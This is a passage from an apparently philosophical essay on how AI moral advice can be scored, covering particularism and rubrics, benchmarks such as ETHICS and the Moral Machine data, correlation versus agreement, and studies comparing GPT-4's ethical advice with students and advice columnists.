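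A rubric that followed Ross could list features that always improve a reply, but it couldn't give them fixed weights. Gaut similarly holds that a moral flaw in an artwork always counts against the work, but by varying amounts.

Ross and Dancy often agree about what to do. Suppose someone has promised to help with a robbery. Ross could say that the promise counts a little but is outweighed by the wrongness of robbery, and Dancy could say that such a promise doesn't count at all. Both would tell the person not to help. A scorer who looks only at the verdict can ignore this disagreement, but one who gives points for relevant considerations has to decide whether mentioning the promise earns a point.

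In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept for the sake of argument that reasons are holistic, but deny that particularism follows, because a rule can include the defeaters and enablers. For example, a rule might state that a remark's being funny is a reason to make it if the audience will enjoy it and it isn't offensive. Kant arguably held a view of this kind about happiness. On this view, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the act is consistent with the categorical imperative, his basic moral principle, and otherwise counts for nothing.

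Holism shows that short rules that give each feature a fixed number of points are wrong, but longer rules might still be right. Dancy answers that such principles would be "cosmic accidents", true only by luck. McKeever and Ridge respond that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness simply were pleasure without malice, the principle that pleasure is good unless it is malicious would not be an accident.

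They also argue directly for principles. A person of practical wisdom gets the right answer in a wide range of new situations. They think this would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations could serve as reasons, with a finite number of defeaters and enablers that work in regular ways. Critics reply that this overestimates how wise anyone is, and that moral skill may fail in completely new circumstances. The dispute is hard to settle, because measuring how reliable the best judges are would require another way to find the right answers.

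Richard Holton takes a position between the two sides. He thinks that every moral truth is explained by some principle, but that no finite set of principles explains them all, so new cases can always require new principles.

Brad Hooker defends rules because people cooperate better when they can predict what others will do, and shared rules such as "don't steal" make that easier. Dancy answers that we can rely on people by and large to do what is right in the circumstances, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without first agreeing on principles of rationality. Chappell compares Gerry, who follows principles, with Patty, who judges the reasons in each case. Others can learn to predict both, but Gerry is easier to predict, partly because any fact that Patty treats as a reason for an act today might be a reason against it tomorrow.

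Generalists have a difficulty here too, because the more exceptions they add to their rules to satisfy Dancy, the less predictable the people who follow those rules become.

Rules can also help with special pleading, in which people sincerely but wrongly conclude that their own case is an exception. A principle that someone adopts before her own interests are at stake is harder to bend later. Dancy thinks the remedy is to look at the case again as hard as one can. This seems optimistic, since someone who has misjudged a case in her own favour is likely to do so again. Similarly, when a company scores its own AI system, its staff have less room to favour the system's responses if they write the criteria before seeing them.

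Particularists worry that people who rely on rules force unusual cases into familiar categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research in other fields suggesting that rules often outperform expert judgement. The meta-analysis it cites compares clinical with mechanical prediction, and later events can show which prediction was right. Moral judgements aren't usually checked this way, so the research is only weak evidence for moral rules.

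### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, have the generalist argument that bears most directly on machine scoring. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn a word such as "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply the word correctly to new cases.
3. If wrong acts had nothing in common that a non-moral description could capture, the examples would give a learner no guidance about new cases.
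4. So wrong acts have something in common at that level. There is a pattern to learn.

They illustrate the role of description with a broken promise. Someone hears that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and changes her mind. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and goes back to her original view. She changes her judgement each time because she has learned another fact that can be stated in non-moral terms.

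The pattern can be complicated. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains this with Wittgenstein's remark that games have no single feature in common. Some games might share one feature, others a second and others a third, so that every game has at least one of the three. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern. People who have learned it may be unable to state it.

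They add that moral words apply to things because of how those things are. This is why people ask a defender of abortion to explain how infanticide differs. If nothing non-moral connected the acts we call wrong, it would be incredible that we all managed to apply the word to the same ones.

If they are right, a machine might also be able to learn the pattern from examples. But the argument doesn't establish how many examples this would take, or that the pattern shows up in the information a machine gets, which for a language model scoring a reply is usually just text.

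Dancy replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that we can learn moral concepts from instances even if those instances lack the sort of similarity that only a generalist can accept. Part of his case rests on experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, which suggest that people learn many concepts from typical members. Her subjects took longer to identify a penguin as a bird than to identify a robin as one. Tsu suggests that if they were checking for a feature that all birds share, it's unclear why the penguin should take longer.

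Another reply draws on McDowell. Tsu describes a grown man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, the respect children owe their parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances, spot what they had in common, and still not see why they showed filial piety. On this view, learning a moral word means learning to share the outlook of the people who use it, and a list of common features wouldn't be enough to teach it.

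These replies show that a learner need not find one feature that all wrong acts share. They are less successful against the idea that there is some regularity to learn. Being similar to a robin is itself a regularity, and a computer can calculate how similar two descriptions are. The foreigner in Tsu's example may only need to see many more cases, including the other things that Chinese people say and do about their parents.

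Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might learn from cases and generalise to new ones without using any principles. Guarini (2013) tested this suggestion on a very small network in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or lets the other die. Most cases also include a motive, such as revenge, or a consequence, such as saving many innocent lives. The network had to classify each case as permissible or impermissible. It had 24 internal units, so Guarini could treat each of the 326 cases as a point in a 24-dimensional space and see which cases the network placed close together.

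In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden that was forced on her, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Guarini designed it to resemble abortion after rape. The network classified the killing as impermissible, as he had trained it to, but placed the case closer to the permissible ones. He thinks Jill's freedom and privacy counted towards permissibility but the killing outweighed them. This sounds closer to Ross's view than to Dancy's. But Guarini had given whole types of case the same label during training, so it isn't surprising that the network picked up general tendencies.

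Much of the disagreement comes from what the two sides mean by a pattern and a principle. According to Chappell, Dancy requires a principle to determine and explain the moral status of every action, to be learnable, and to guide people in new cases. A pattern with ten thousand alternatives would explain very little, and nobody could use a written version of it. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith could be right that there is a pattern while Dancy is right that there are no principles in his sense. A pattern would be enough for a scoring rule, which only has to rank responses correctly.

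### What uncodifiability means for scoring rules

Uncodifiability is the biggest problem for a rubric of general criteria applied to every case. Suppose such a rubric gives a point to any reply that respects people's right to information about their own affairs. Someone notices the father who asked not to hear about money, and adds an exception for people who have said they don't want to know. Someone else points out a man who said this before he knew his children would sell his house. If McDowell is right, the list of exceptions never ends. If McKeever and Ridge are right, it ends but could be very long.

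General rubrics can still be useful even if moral judgement can't be fully codified. The rules will fail in some cases, but not necessarily in most, and a score that averages many cases can tolerate some errors. But these errors will tend to occur in unusual cases, which are often the ones in which a person most needs good advice.

A rubric for a single case, like those in MoReBench, is less vulnerable. Its author knows the facts about this father and this house, and can therefore tell from the start whether many of the possible defeaters are present. Holton's view suggests that such rubrics could all be correct even though no general rubric is. But the wording of a criterion can still cause trouble. McDowell notes that any general formula will contain terms with hard cases of their own, and "responds tactfully" is clearly such a term.

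McDowell's argument applies least to a scorer that learns from examples, because his exceptions are to rules that someone has formulated, and such a scorer has no written rule. He allows that a physiological mechanism might give us good reason to expect steady behaviour from people, and his argument doesn't rule out a mechanism in a machine that tracks good moral judgement.

Nobody can see directly what rule such a scorer follows. If a rubric gives reply A a point for listing the relatives, the daughter can object to that item, but if a trained scorer simply prefers reply A, she can only collect more scores and guess at the reason. Guarini could partly see how his network arranged its cases, but it had 24 internal units, and today's language models are vastly larger.

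Wittgenstein's example is a more serious problem for machines than for people. A trained scorer may agree with human judges on a thousand replies and then diverge on the next one, like the man who wrote 1004. McDowell thinks we can be confident that people won't diverge like this because we share a human nature and a way of life. A machine has learned from the products of that way of life, mainly text, without living it. We therefore have less reason to be confident in trained scorers, which makes them the hardest to check even though they avoid the problem of uncodifiability.

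### How far moral judgement resembles literary judgement

Moral words are a lot like the words critics use. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "courageous" thick, because they describe and evaluate at the same time. McDowell argued that there may be no way to group exactly the things such a word applies to without using evaluative language. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be broken down into a description plus an evaluation must accept both this view and particularism. Sibley made a similar claim about "delicate". A grader deciding whether "You're doing so well" is condescending has the same difficulty as a critic deciding whether a pale vase is delicate.

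Context also matters, because a joke can comfort one grieving person and hurt another, just as humour can strengthen or weaken a tragedy.

Moral reasons can also direct attention, as Isenberg thought critics' reasons do. When an argument about a hard case runs out, people say "Don't you see?", and McDowell thinks a skilful description of the case can then get someone to see the point. In a famous example from Judith Thomson's essay on abortion, you wake up in hospital to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected you to a violinist, who will die if you walk away. Thomson compares this to pregnancy after rape, and the comparison has changed the minds of some people who thought abortion was wrong in such cases.

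Her example does more than direct attention, though, because, as Guarini points out, someone who agrees that the two cases are morally similar but judges them differently has to name a difference that matters. Critics face less pressure to justify such differences in judgement. A reader can enjoy regular metre in one poem and find it monotonous in another without being accused of treating the second poem unfairly.

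Morality also has prohibitions. Chappell asks how a particularist could explain why there is a reason against every imaginable act of killing an innocent person. Unless this is an astonishing coincidence, there is a rule behind it. People often treat such rules as final and say "But that would be murder" to end a discussion, whereas a critic could not end one by pointing out that something would be a subplot.

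Rebecca Stangl thinks a virtue such as mercy can sometimes help make an act wrong, for instance when justice required something else, whereas a vice always counts against an act. If she is right, it's safer for a scoring rule to have a fixed penalty for cruelty than a fixed reward for mercy, although the grader still has to recognise cruelty.

Another difference is that we have duties to other people, so bad advice about a dying man may wrong him or his daughter, while a dull poem wrongs nobody. Stephen Darwall argues that people can hold each other accountable for their obligations only if they can state the relevant principles publicly. Particularists reply that the reasons specific to the case are enough. On either view, a person with a complaint should get reasons she can examine, and a number from a scorer nobody can interpret doesn't provide them.

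Finally, some of the harm that advice can do depends on facts that anyone can check. Suppose a reply assured the daughter that her father had no legal claim to the money from the house. A lawyer could check this, and if it was false, a grader could mark the reply down without relying on anything like taste. No similar check can show that a poem is bad. But the lawyer couldn't tell the grader how much the father's distress should count against his right to know.

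## Scoring against fixed answers

An answer key gives one verdict for each case. This makes scoring easy and very reliable, since anyone who applies the same key to the same answers gets the same total. But the key doesn't show how competing considerations should be weighed, such as how much a father's distress should count against his right to know. Whoever chooses the cases and decides the verdicts makes the moral judgements before scoring begins.

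### The ETHICS dataset

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ETHICS in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It has more than 100,000 items in five categories. These invented examples imitate the formats:

- Commonsense morality: "I poured my soup through the neighbour's letterbox." Is this clearly wrong?
- Deontology, the family of theories that emphasises duties: "Could you feed my cat this weekend?" "No, because your cat is grey." Is that a reasonable excuse? Other items ask what duties come with a role, such as being a teacher.
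- Justice: "I usually drive my nephew to school, but I didn't today because he has a new bicycle." Is that a reasonable explanation?
- Virtue ethics: a boy owns up to breaking a window. Does he show honesty?
- Utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if it produces the most well-being: which is more pleasant, finding a seat on the train or finding a wet one?

Paid online crowdworkers supplied the labels, and the builders dropped items on which the labellers agreed too little. The builders wanted to test whether a model knows the basics of morality, and a model that accepts the excuse about the grey cat has a fault that almost anyone would recognise. The labellers came from English-speaking countries, but a group of annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels, so most of these verdicts are not peculiar to those countries.

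The score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. In the justice, deontology and virtue categories, items come in groups of close variants, and a model gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. Random guessing would get half of single yes-or-no items right, but only one in sixteen groups of four. A score of 60% therefore means different things in different categories. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 2020 models had a promising but incomplete ability to predict the labels.

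*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 items in the same categories, also excludes items on which evaluators disagreed. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it removes the cases in which people most want advice. Crowdworkers would probably disagree about whether the daughter should tell her dying father about the house, so that item would be excluded. Even if it were kept, the key couldn't score reply A or reply B, because neither gives a plain yes or no.

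### Relabelling the items

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as academic philosophers, checked the ETHICS benchmark's answer key by hand in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024). They relabelled 100 random prompts from each of the three categories named after moral theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics).

Each utilitarian pair contains two scenarios, and the answer key records which one crowdworkers judged more pleasant. Two philosophers disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the pairs, so a model that always gave the philosophers' answers would score about 81%. To score 95%, a model would have to match the crowdworkers' answers on at least 14 of the 19 disputed pairs in every 100. Above 81%, a higher score shows better judgement only if the crowdworkers were right about those pairs.

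It isn't obvious that the original labelers were wrong. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin describe their own labels as more "expert", but a philosophy degree doesn't give anyone special authority on whether a wet train seat is worse than no seat. The sample is also only 100 pairs, so the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

Their other findings depend less on whose taste is better. They judged that 17% of the utilitarian prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts need more context before anyone can answer them correctly. The best response to such a prompt might be a question, as in reply B, but a question earns no credit under the answer key.

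A further 18% of the deontology prompts can be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible. If the excuse for not feeding the cat were "No, because I have moved to the sun," a model could reject it without knowing anything about obligations. These prompts don't overlap with the ones that need more context, since physical knowledge alone is enough to answer them. Together, the two groups make up 26% of the sample for a category that is supposed to test reasoning about duties.

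Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also object that the categories don't test the theories they are named after. Only one version of utilitarianism, called hedonism, holds that pleasure alone matters. Rule utilitarians follow rules, as deontologists do, but choose them for their consequences. An item that tests only whether a model can recognise an acceptable excuse can't distinguish rule utilitarianism from deontology. This problem of construct validity matters a great deal when testing whether a model understands Kant, but less when testing only whether it recognises a bad excuse.

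They also doubt that knowing moral theory has much to do with acting well, and suggest that a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire would be a more promising starting point. Psychologists have tested that questionnaire carefully on people, but the testing may not carry over to machines, since Jung and colleagues found that models' questionnaire scores poorly matched the advice the models gave.

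Researchers still use ETHICS as a reference point. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) include it among representative benchmarks in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*. But this kind of scoring has little left to measure in newer models. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of human annotators 88.3% to 88.9% of the time, while agreement among the annotators was 88.1%. The leading models agreed with one another on 91.2% of verdicts.

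Once a model agrees with the majority about as often as people agree with each other, the remaining disagreements are hard to interpret. Some will be the model's mistakes, some will be the majority's, and some may involve cases with no single right answer. The same study compared the kinds of reasons people and models selected and reports that their moral grounds differed, which can't be measured with an answer key that contains only verdicts.

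### Popular verdicts as a key

ETHICS was limited to cases on which people agree, whereas the Moral Machine experiment collected opinions on cases where they disagree. It was an online game, offered in several languages, about a self-driving car that can't avoid an accident. Players chose between two outcomes, such as killing passengers or pedestrians, the young or the elderly, people crossing legally or jaywalkers, and people of higher or lower social status.

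Researchers can use the players' choices as an answer key by counting the more popular outcome as correct, or by measuring how closely a model's preferences follow the average. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* tested models on such scenarios in 2024, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the comparison in 2025 to many more models, including several versions of GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. Comparing models with people in this way is reasonable, but it is a mistake to treat the more human-like model as the more ethical one.

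LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that data on what people say they prefer do not establish what a car ought to do. If most players chose to save a rich pedestrian over a poor one, a model would gain points for making the same choice. According to LaCroix and Luccioni, the researchers who ran the experiment were careful to call their data descriptive, but several of them have used the data to propose a system that makes ethical decisions by voting.

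LaCroix also thinks that people who use dilemmas as test questions misunderstand what dilemmas are for. Most people say they would divert the trolley in the standard trolley problem but would refuse to push someone off a footbridge to stop it, although the number of deaths is the same in both cases. Philosophers compare the cases to find out what explains the difference. LaCroix concludes that a dilemma doesn't show which action is correct.

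He is right that the thought experiment doesn't supply an answer, but there may still be one. Many philosophers are confident that pushing the person is wrong, and they use that verdict as evidence against theories that recommend pushing. A benchmark builder who wanted to include the footbridge case in an answer key would need an argument for the verdict, rather than a count of votes.

### Correlation and agreement

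Some studies ask people and models to rate acts on a scale and then report the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. It doesn't measure whether the numbers are the same. Suppose that people and a model rate four acts from 1 (very wrong) to 10 (very good):

| Act | People's average | Model's rating |
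|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | 9 | 7 |
| Giving a friend the blunt criticism she asked for | 7 | 5 |
| Leaving a party without saying goodbye | 5 | 3 |
| Reading a partner's private messages | 3 | 1 |

The model's scores are always two points lower than people's, so they never match. To calculate the correlation, we first subtract each column's mean from its scores. The mean is 6 for people and 4 for the model, and both columns become 3, 1, −1 and −3. We then multiply the two numbers in each row and add the products, which gives 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. Finally, we divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares, which is √(20 × 20) = 20. The correlation is 20/20 = 1, the highest possible value.

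The difference between the columns could still matter to a user. If a rating of 5 or more means an act is acceptable, three of these acts are acceptable by people's ratings but only two by the model's, which put leaving the party below 5. A model that exaggerated people's ratings, doubling each one's distance from the middle of a long enough scale, would also correlate perfectly with them.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues (2025) found differences of this sort when they compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as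 better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

The models' ratings were also coarse. Across the 60 situations, one model used only 9 different values and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57. This is partly because averaging over hundreds of people produces many in-between values. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently, and rescaling the scores cannot separate them.

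A high correlation can also depend on the exact cases tested. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's on 464 scenarios. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) took 30 of these and changed their meaning by altering a few words, sometimes only a single letter. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him".

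In another item, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People rated this 2.56 on average, where higher numbers mean more moral, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.70. When the item was changed so that the person pays off debts before buying food for their children, the human average dropped to −0.32, but the model's rating rose slightly to 3.81. People also disagreed with each other much more about the new version, which an average doesn't show. The model resembles Sibley's man without taste, who gives the right answers until someone makes a small change to the object. One item can't show how often this happens, but any benchmark builder could easily check for it by changing words in familiar cases.

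### Matching values and applying norms

Even perfect agreement with people would not show that a model can reason from a moral principle to a verdict. Kierans and colleagues separate two tasks that benchmarks often treat as one. They define the first, the moral value problem, as predicting P(*j* | *q*, *π*), the probability that a member of some population *π* will give judgement *j* on moral question *q*. If 70% of a population would tell the father about the house and 30% wouldn't, a model succeeds by predicting those proportions.

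Their second task is the moral norm problem. A model gets a question *q* and a moral theory *T*, and must produce a judgement *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* and the morally relevant features of the case. A model given a theory that forbids all deception would have to work out whether silence about the house deceives the father, and show how its answer follows.

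Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other. A model might predict the 70% from patterns in its training text without being able to derive anything from a principle. It might also derive a verdict correctly from a theory that most people reject.

Kierans and colleagues think that researchers often claim to measure moral reasoning when they have measured only what a model treats as important. Their example, the LLM Ethics Benchmark (2025), defines moral reasoning partly as applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but its scoring relies on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about. A high score for care shows only that a model treats harm as important. A utilitarian and a Kantian both care about harm but can reach opposite verdicts, because the utilitarian would add up the harms to everyone affected, while the Kantian would refuse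 to use one person merely as a means, however much harm this prevented.

The distinction is useful, but the second task assumes that good moral reasoning means deriving judgements from principles, which McDowell and Dancy deny. Someone who simply saw that the daughter should wait for her father to ask would fail the test, however wise the judgement was. Kierans and colleagues also acknowledge that a system has to identify the relevant features of a case before applying a norm, and that nobody has a general method for testing this beyond the features a benchmark's designers thought of.

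An answer key for the norm problem would also be correct only relative to a moral theory. It could show that a verdict follows from Kant's principles, but not that Kant was right. Kierans and colleagues want experts to build datasets for several theories, so that users could compare how well a model applies each one. Users would still have to decide which theory should guide the advice.

### Is an ethics benchmark impossible?

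The published version of LaCroix and Luccioni's paper, from 2025, gives two arguments that no benchmark could measure how ethical a system is. The first concerns the nature of ethics:

1. A benchmark compares a system's outputs with a ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each case.
2. A benchmark for ethics therefore needs moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and we must be able to know those facts.
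3. Moral realists believe that there are such facts, but many philosophers disagree. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, and error theorists think that all moral claims are false.
4. Builders of ethics benchmarks assume that realism is true without defending it.
5. If realism is false, their benchmarks measure something else, such as preferences or social conventions.

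These premises show that an ethics benchmark is impossible if realism is false, but LaCroix and Luccioni say they aren't taking a side on realism. The premises therefore support only the weaker conclusion that builders have claimed more than they can support. LaCroix and Luccioni seem to have noticed this gap. In their 2022 draft, they introduced this part of the paper as showing "why it is impossible to benchmark ethical behaviour". In the published version, they introduce it as showing that people take claims about ethics for granted, although the abstract still includes the word "impossible".

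Their second argument is meant to work even if realism is true. A dataset can't include every situation, because there are potentially infinitely many. Rare situations will eventually occur, and a mistake in one may be serious. For example, a self-driving car could kill someone if it mishandles an unfamiliar accident, whereas the worst a chess program can do in an unfamiliar position is lose the game.

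A benchmark tests a model in only some of the situations it may meet, so a high score is not a guarantee. Driving tests have the same limitation. An examiner sees half an hour of driving on a few roads, and the candidate may later meet black ice. We still treat a pass as limited evidence that someone can drive, and we keep watching how people drive afterwards. A benchmark score is weaker evidence because we know less about how machines generalise, but it is still evidence.

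So the case for impossibility depends on the second premise, that a ground truth for ethics has to consist of independent moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a computer can learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of zebras, and we can mark its answers, even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that the pictures are real and that people agree on what counts as a unicorn. If there are no moral facts, they say, we can at most have accurate data about preferences, values or conventions.

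This reply still allows a benchmark to have correct answers as long as people agree on a standard. People agree about many moral cases, including most of those in ETHICS. An examiner can mark a paper on traffic law without believing that the law existed before anyone wrote it. In the same way, a benchmark builder can count how often a model matches a set of verdicts without assuming moral realism, as long as they declare those verdicts to be the standard and state whose they are and how they were collected.

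Moral realism also wouldn't help much with building the answer key. A realist has no instrument for detecting moral facts, so they would have to ask people, consult experts or reason about the cases, just as an anti-realist would. The two could produce the same verdicts while disagreeing about what makes them correct.

An anti-realist who builds a benchmark can even use its scores to make moral claims. Emotivists condemn cruelty as readily as anyone else, and an emotivist who fills the answer key with verdicts she endorses can sincerely say that a low-scoring model gives bad advice. Other people can then dispute her verdicts. An error theorist couldn't make such claims so easily, but would have the same difficulty with every other moral claim.

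LaCroix and Luccioni's best point still holds. A company could train a car on the Moral Machine data, score well against the same data and advertise the car as more ethical than its competitor's. The score would show only that the car's choices resemble those of the people who played the game. The advertisement would be more accurate, though less impressive, if it said the car was scored against those players' choices.

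### Talking about values instead

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend asking how far a system is aligned with some set of values. They treat alignment as a problem of delegation. A person, the principal, gives a task to a system, the agent, and things can go wrong if the system pursues a different objective or if one of them has information the other lacks. In their view, values are "unambiguously relative", so anyone who uses the word has to say which values they mean and whose.

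The proposal still allows for measurement. To find out how far a system is aligned with the values of a hospital's patients, for example, someone would have to collect cases, record what those patients value and compare the system's responses with those values. This procedure differs from a benchmark only in what is claimed for it. LaCroix and Luccioni say that talking about values doesn't commit anyone to a standard for benchmarking, but it's hard to see how to judge a degree of alignment without one.

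The proposal would show whose judgments a score reflects, which the word "ethical" tends to hide. A hospital told that a model "agrees with 88% of majority verdicts from these annotators" can check whether the annotators resemble its patients, but it can't do so if told only that the model is "88% ethical." The same practice would have helped readers of ETHICS, whose title refers to values that everyone shares but whose labels come from crowdworkers.

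But a system can be perfectly aligned with bad values. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that customers might prefer a car that always protects its passengers, even when the ethical choice is to swerve and spare five pedestrians. A manufacturer could give them that car and report excellent alignment. A critic of the car would have to claim that the customers' values are worse than some others, which is the kind of ethical claim the change of vocabulary was supposed to avoid.

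LaCroix and Luccioni accept that somebody must still work out which values are appropriate. Calling values relative doesn't settle which ones are. A moral realist can agree that people hold different values and still think some of them are mistaken. If "relative" means that nobody is ever mistaken about values, the proposal does depend on a disputed position in metaethics.

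## Scoring by human ratings

Human raters can score responses that an answer key can't. Researchers ask people, often members of the public paid through an online platform, to rate responses to moral questions, then average the ratings. Nobody has to write down in advance what makes a response good.

But whoever collects the ratings has to choose a question, and "raters preferred reply A" means little unless we know what it was. Suppose a hundred people read replies A and B. If they are asked which is more thorough, nearly all of them will choose A. A may also win if they are asked which they agree with, because B mostly asks the daughter something and leaves little to agree or disagree with. B could win if they are asked which they would rather receive when their own father is dying.

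The rating format also affects the result. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Some raters saw one piece of advice per dilemma and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other raters saw both pieces and had to pick the more useful one. They picked GPT-4's 57% of the time.

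These results are compatible because a rater who would give both pieces a 5 still has to choose one, and even a very slight preference counts as a full vote. But a headline that 57% of people prefer a machine's moral advice would give a different impression from one that the advice scored a tenth of a point higher.

### Moral Turing tests

A computer passes a Turing test if human judges can't tell its answers from a person's. Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the judges compare what a person and a machine say about right and wrong. They noticed that a machine could fail this test by giving better answers than people do, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are more moral. The machine passes this version if it does at least as well as the person.

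In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on GPT-4. They first asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters picked the best student answer for each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each.

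The researchers then showed the ten pairs to 286 US adults without mentioning computers. Participants compared the answers in each pair on ten qualities, such as which answer they agreed with more and which author seemed more trustworthy. They could say they had no preference. Scores for each quality ranged from −10, for someone who chose GPT-4 in all ten pairs, to +10, for someone who always chose the student.

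The average was −2.96 for intelligence, −2.10 for agreement, −1.54 for trustworthiness and −1.17 for virtue. On virtue, people chose GPT-4 only about one more time than the student in every ten choices. The average for compassion was 0.01, so people favored neither.

Participants then learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and tried to say which. Between 58% and 82% of them got it right, depending on the act. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, though it passed the comparative one.

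It is less clear what the raters were rewarding. Hardly anyone thinks armed robbery is acceptable, so for that item the raters were mostly comparing two explanations of something they already believed. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken a hard-working person's money to feed his addictions. GPT-4 wrote about "the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". GPT-4's wording sounds more like a textbook, and a rater might well call it more intelligent without thinking its author understands robbery any better.

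GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324, even though the researchers had asked it to be brief. When participants later said how the two kinds of answer differed, 70% mentioned length and 70% mentioned word choice. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. That is plausible, but the original experiment can't confirm it, because the researchers didn't vary the style while keeping the reasons the same. Aharoni and colleagues point out that style and reasons may be hard to separate anyway, since readers partly use word choice to work out what a writer means.

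### Comparisons with professional advisers

Professional advice columnists are a harder standard to beat than undergraduates. For *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with two answers, the columnist's and ChatGPT's. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic.

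Two years later, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Appiah in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct", but the difference in nuance was not significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with some skepticism because the dilemmas in the column are so difficult.

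Meincke and colleagues designed their comparison to address several of these doubts. Some of the columns that Dillion and colleagues used may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could have seen Appiah's answers. Meincke and colleagues used only columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's answers as an example, so that raters would be less likely to choose an answer for its style.

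The study also included raters with more relevant experience. Members of the public chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, MBA students 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. Only the public's preference was statistically significant. Just eleven experts made this comparison, and their choices are consistent with anything from two-to-one odds in favour of Appiah to three-to-one odds in favour of GPT-4. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether experts agree with the public.

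These studies measure perceived moral expertise, the impression that an adviser is good at moral questions. This impression is worth measuring because people are more likely to follow an adviser who impresses them. For this reason, Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may uncritically accept harmful advice from machines.

A rater's general impression of a reply is weak evidence that its advice is good. Raters can give credit only for what they notice. When a user asks for advice about a dying father, a rater who has never sat with a dying parent may not realise how much depends on what the father keeps asking. A general impression also mixes several abilities together. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) distinguishes identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending something that fits the result.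 A rater who calls one reply more thoughtful than another could have any of these in mind, or could just have enjoyed reading it.

### What raters believe about the source

In all the comparisons so far, people judged quality without being told the source. In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues tested what happens when raters know it. They randomly divided 642 people into three groups and used the same newspaper dilemmas.

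- The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time.
- The second group read both pieces of advice, with labels saying who had written each, and chose GPT-4's as more useful 46.8% of the time.
- The third group read the same advice without labels and chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time.

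The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% suggests that people become more open to machine advice once they have read some, though part of the rise may come from the change of question, since the first group chose an adviser and the second chose a text. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, and only the labels differed. The labels lowered the share who chose GPT-4 by about seven percentage points.

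Whether a benchmark should hide the source of a response from raters depends on its purpose. A builder who wants to compare the texts should hide it. A hospital that plans to offer patients a clearly labelled AI adviser might learn more by showing it, since its patients will know the advice comes from an AI.

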